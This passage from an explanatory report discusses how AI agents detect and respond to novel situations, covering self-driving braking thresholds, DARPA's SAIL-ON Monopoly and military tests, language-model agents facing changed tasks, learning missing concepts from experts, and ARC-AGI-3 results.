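Liu and colleagues break the task into four steps, and their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. First, the robot detects someone or something it hasn't seen before. Second, it characterises the newcomer in terms it already has, such as whether it is a person or a dog and, if it is a person, whether they are a guest or a police officer. Luggage is a useful clue. Third, it responds by greeting a person with luggage and asking their name, ignoring a person without luggage, or calling a member of staff if the moving thing isn't a person. Fourth, it learns by taking pictures of the new guest and storing them under the name the guest gave.

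The first step gives the same result for the guest, the police officer and the dog, since all three are new. The robot can treat them differently only because it already has the terms "person", "luggage" and "moving".

For a self-driving car, the most useful terms often describe relations. Suppose the software can't identify a large bundle. If the bundle sits firmly on the roof of the vehicle ahead, the car can keep its normal distance. If it hangs from the roof by one strap, the car should drop back, and if it is lying in the lane, the car should stop or go round it. Only the bundle's relation to its surroundings differs between these cases. If the bundle were in a shop window, the car would not need to respond, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that agents should save their attention for novelties that affect the task.

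When a car can't describe an object, its default response is to slow down. This reduces the damage if the object turns out to be harmful, and gives the sensors more time to observe it. A car travelling at 13 m/s reaches an object 39 m ahead in three seconds, but at half that speed it takes six. Liu and colleagues expect an agent to revise its description and plan as it sees more, so the car can slow down as a first step as well as a last resort.

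### When does braking pay?

Slowing down has a price too. Suppose braking costs 1, for the delay and discomfort, and hitting a harmful object costs 200. If p is the chance that the object is harmful, and braking always prevents the collision, then:

cost of braking = 1

expected cost of driving on = 200 × p

If braking has a loss of 1 and hitting a harmful object has a loss of 200, a car should brake when the probability that the object is harmful exceeds 0.5%. A car that is 99% sure an object is harmless should therefore brake. These values are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the object might be a person and hitting it has a loss of 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.005%.

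False alarms can make braking the worse choice. The detector in the earlier example checked 100,000 objects and flagged 23 unknown ones and 4,995 familiar ones. Suppose the familiar ones needed no braking. Even if every unknown object were harmful, the chance of harm at each alarm would be 23/5,018, or 0.46%, just below the threshold. Braking at every alarm would incur a loss of 5,018 and prevent a loss of at most 23 × 200 = 4,600. With the better detector, which caught 90 of the 100 unknown objects, braking at every alarm would be worthwhile if more than about 28% of unknown objects were harmful.

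Hard braking could also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the chance of this is 2% and the collision has a cost of 100. This raises the cost of braking from 1 to 3, and the threshold to 1.5%. The car could instead slow down gently. Suppose this has a cost of 0.2 and removes 80% of the expected harm, because any impact would be slower and the car might identify the object in time. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

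| Chance that the object is harmful | Drive on | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10% | 20 | 4.2 | 3 |

With these numbers, slowing gently is best whenever the chance of harm is between 0.125% and 7%.

Cars can safely drive over some objects. Suppose something flat is lying in the lane, and 10% of such objects are harmful, so the car should brake hard. Then the car ahead passes over it and the object lifts in the moving air. If 80% of harmless objects would do this, but only 0.5% of harmful ones, the new chance of harm is:

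0.1 × 0.005 / (0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.07%

The car can now drive on. If the object had stayed flat, the chance of harm would have risen to 36%. The software still cannot identify the object, but one observation of how it moves was enough to change the decision.

Scheirer calls new things that an agent can safely ignore "nuisance novelty", and says that telling them apart from other new things requires calculating regret. He lists the choice of threshold as an open problem. Estimating the probability of damage is at least as hard, because nobody has records of how often a truly new kind of object causes it. The estimate has to come from properties the object shares with familiar ones, such as weight or stiffness.

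### Changing the rules during a game

DARPA's programme on novelty, SAIL-ON, ran from 2019 to 2023 and tested whether agents could cope with changes their designers hadn't prepared them for. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same people often design both the agent and the test, in which case the novelty isn't really unforeseen. DARPA therefore separated the ten teams that built agents from the six that evaluated them, and the evaluators kept their changes secret.

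The test domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Other tests involved recognising images and human activities. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty. Holder and colleagues illustrate these types with chess. For example, a wider board is a new kind of object, and a rule that a capture also removes the capturing piece is a new interaction.

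Each trial began with ordinary games. At some point, the evaluators introduced a change without announcing it and kept it for the rest of the trial. They counted the change as correctly detected only if the agent reported it afterwards and had raised no false alarm. They also counted how many games passed before the report. To measure recovery, they divided the agent's performance after the change by the performance of an ordinary baseline agent before it. If the baseline won 60% of its games before the change and the agent won 45% after it, the score would be 0.75.

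*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the strongest Monopoly agents. The agent tracked quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and used their current values to judge every move. It won 76% of its games against three baseline opponents before any change. The evaluators graded the changes as easy, medium or hard, and the table gives the results in that order.

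| What changed | Correctly detected | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents or the mortgage rate | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Arrangement, such as the order of the properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |
| Classes, such as a new kind of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time, so the agent had almost no advantage left on the hard new classes. The best rival agent did better on these, but still won only 43% of the time. The agent probably struggled because its formula could take in a new rent but had no term for some new kinds of property or action. This is hard to check because the evaluators didn't reveal the changes.

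The agent missed most of the medium and hard changes to the board's arrangement, yet it won as often as before. It read much of the current state of the board directly, so it could use the new layout without detecting the change. Holder and colleagues likewise report that, across the whole programme, how well agents performed after a change didn't depend directly on whether they detected it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report how often their agent detected changes, but not how many games it needed to detect them.

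Another of the programme's lessons raises doubts about Liu and colleagues' sequence. Several teams developed ways to characterise novelty, but these didn't significantly help their agents adapt. This may be because the agents had to describe each change using the programme's own categories. An evaluator can mark an answer such as "interaction", but a player needs more than that category to choose a move.

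The programme's military test tied an agent's description of the novelty more closely to its decision about how to act. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) explains that an agent scored 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 if it detected the novelty but characterised it only well enough to justify aborting, which served the same purpose as braking.

### Noticing a change and working out what it is

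Language-model agents provide clearer evidence that characterisation can help. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, they changed something its solution relied on. For example, if a solution saved its results in a certain folder, they would make that folder read-only. The task was still possible, but the agent had to find another way or restore access to the folder.

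On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97% to 75%. When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, but not what to do about it, the models recovered 72% of the loss on average. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding out what was wrong.

The models often recognised that something had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both did so in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 79% and revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because the study kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once and used GPT-5.5 to judge which stage each attempt had reached.

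Training in changed environments helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, handle them. Training on ordinary tasks alone raised its success rate on changed tasks only from 7% to 11%. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed versions of the other half raised it to 29%. It reached 38% when the model also had to label each action with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

These agents were based on language models, so they already had most of the concepts they needed, such as that of a read-only folder. When a concept is missing, a different kind of learner is necessary.

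### Asking for a missing concept

Liu and colleagues suggest three ways for an agent to learn how to respond to an object it cannot identify. A car that meets an unfamiliar black patch could ask its passenger, who might say that it is tar. It could copy the car in front, if that car drives over the patch without trouble. Or it could learn by trial and error, which they consider very dangerous on a road.

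Another weakness of trial and error is that a cautious agent may never run the trial. In an experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), lava that had destroyed the agent became harmless and opened up a shortcut. DreamerV2, an agent that learns a neural model of its world, didn't adapt. This may be because an agent that always avoids lava gets no evidence that the lava has changed. Similarly, a car that always stops at black patches will never learn which ones are safe.

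Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built a learner that works out when it lacks a concept and asks an expert for it. In their example, an agent grows barley. It chooses a grain and a fertiliser, observes the harvest and receives a reward. It picks the action a with the highest expected reward, given what it has observed, b:

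expected reward of a = sum over outcomes s of P(s | a, b) × R(s)

At first, the agent assumes that the reward depends only on the yield and the protein content. Suppose two harvests are the same in every way the agent can describe, but one earns a reward of 40 and the other 25. No function R of the known outcomes can give both rewards, so a concept must be missing. The same test applied to the scrapyard magnet, where two scenes with the same description required different predictions. The agent asks the expert what else it should care about, and the expert might answer "bad publicity".

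Conflicting advice can also reveal a gap in the agent's knowledge. If the expert recommends pesticide in one season and advises against it in another that looks the same to the agent, the agent asks what was different. The expert might answer that the temperature was high. The expert can also volunteer an action the agent has never considered, such as applying fungicide.

Each new concept is missing from the agent's old records. The agent has no record, for instance, of how hot the earlier seasons were. So it discards its detailed counts, but uses the probabilities it had estimated from them as a starting point.

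Innes and colleagues tested this on ten artificial problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables. The agent started with only two of them and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, including the expert's messages. They measured how far the rewards from its choices fell short of the best possible, with rewards ranging from 0 to 50. In the problem where the agent did best, its average shortfall was 0.34, compared with 1.85 for a learner that never added a concept and 0.08 for one that started with all 21 variables. In the problem where it did worst, its average shortfall was 0.97, compared with 3.05 and 0.03 for those two learners.

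The learner can therefore acquire new primitives, which recombination alone can't provide. But it relied heavily on the expert. Innes and colleagues assumed that the expert was always truthful and knew the whole problem, and that the agent could observe anything once it had heard the word for it. A car that learns the term "black ice" from a passenger still needs some way to detect the ice.

### ARC-AGI-3

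Some of the strongest current agents can work out unfamiliar rules without an expert. The best-known test of this ability is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of small video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the possibility that some things pursue goals, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

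People could solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a completed level earns full credit only if the agent needs no more actions than first-time human players, and that later levels count for more. The models may therefore have completed more than 1% of the levels.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

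The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game with these settings, although no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. An agent that keeps losing its reasoning has to work out the same object repeatedly, a little like Uber's software when it discarded the woman's earlier positions.

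ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for them. A general-purpose model can therefore build a compact description of an unfamiliar world from its own observations, without a designer listing the objects and relations. This is strong evidence that current AI can handle some kinds of situations it was not trained on.

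The score doesn't show that every rule was correct. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a level while several explanations are still possible. For example, a player who opens a door by pushing a red block onto a switch may conclude that only red blocks work, when any block would. An agent with wrong rules should need extra moves in later levels, so a near-perfect score makes serious mistakes unlikely, but a rule could still be wrong if no later level tests it.

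### What a safe game leaves out

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can learn what an object does by touching it, because a failed experiment uses up only moves. Nothing changes until the agent acts, and thinking doesn't count as an action. Games can include an undo key. The first level is deliberately easy, and the designers checked that people could solve each game, usually within a few minutes.

A car that meets an unfamiliar object can slow down and watch it, or see what happens to the car in front, but it can't safely test whether the object is solid by driving into it. Some robots can test objects by touching them. A warehouse robot, for example, could gently push an unfamiliar box before trying to lift it. But even a gentle push could break a glass object or set off a machine, so the robot needs some idea of the object's properties before it can choose a safe test.

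Perception is also much easier in the games. The agent receives the exact grid, in which each cell has one of 16 colours. On a road, the agent has to separate the object from its background, perhaps at night or in rain, before it can work out any rules.

The games also define success. The player has to discover the goal, but completing a level confirms it. A car's designers, however, have to decide how much a needless stop matters compared with a collision, and how to divide the risk between the passenger, the driver behind and someone crossing the road. Exploration can improve the car's estimate of p, but it can't determine whether the penalty for a collision should be 200 or 20,000.

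The required reliability also differs. Sifakis says that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. Waymo's 2025 fleet of 3,067 cars would have to drive day and night for about 3.7 years to accumulate that many hours. A perfect score on a set of games can't establish that level of reliability, especially when the agent could make mistakes before solving each game.
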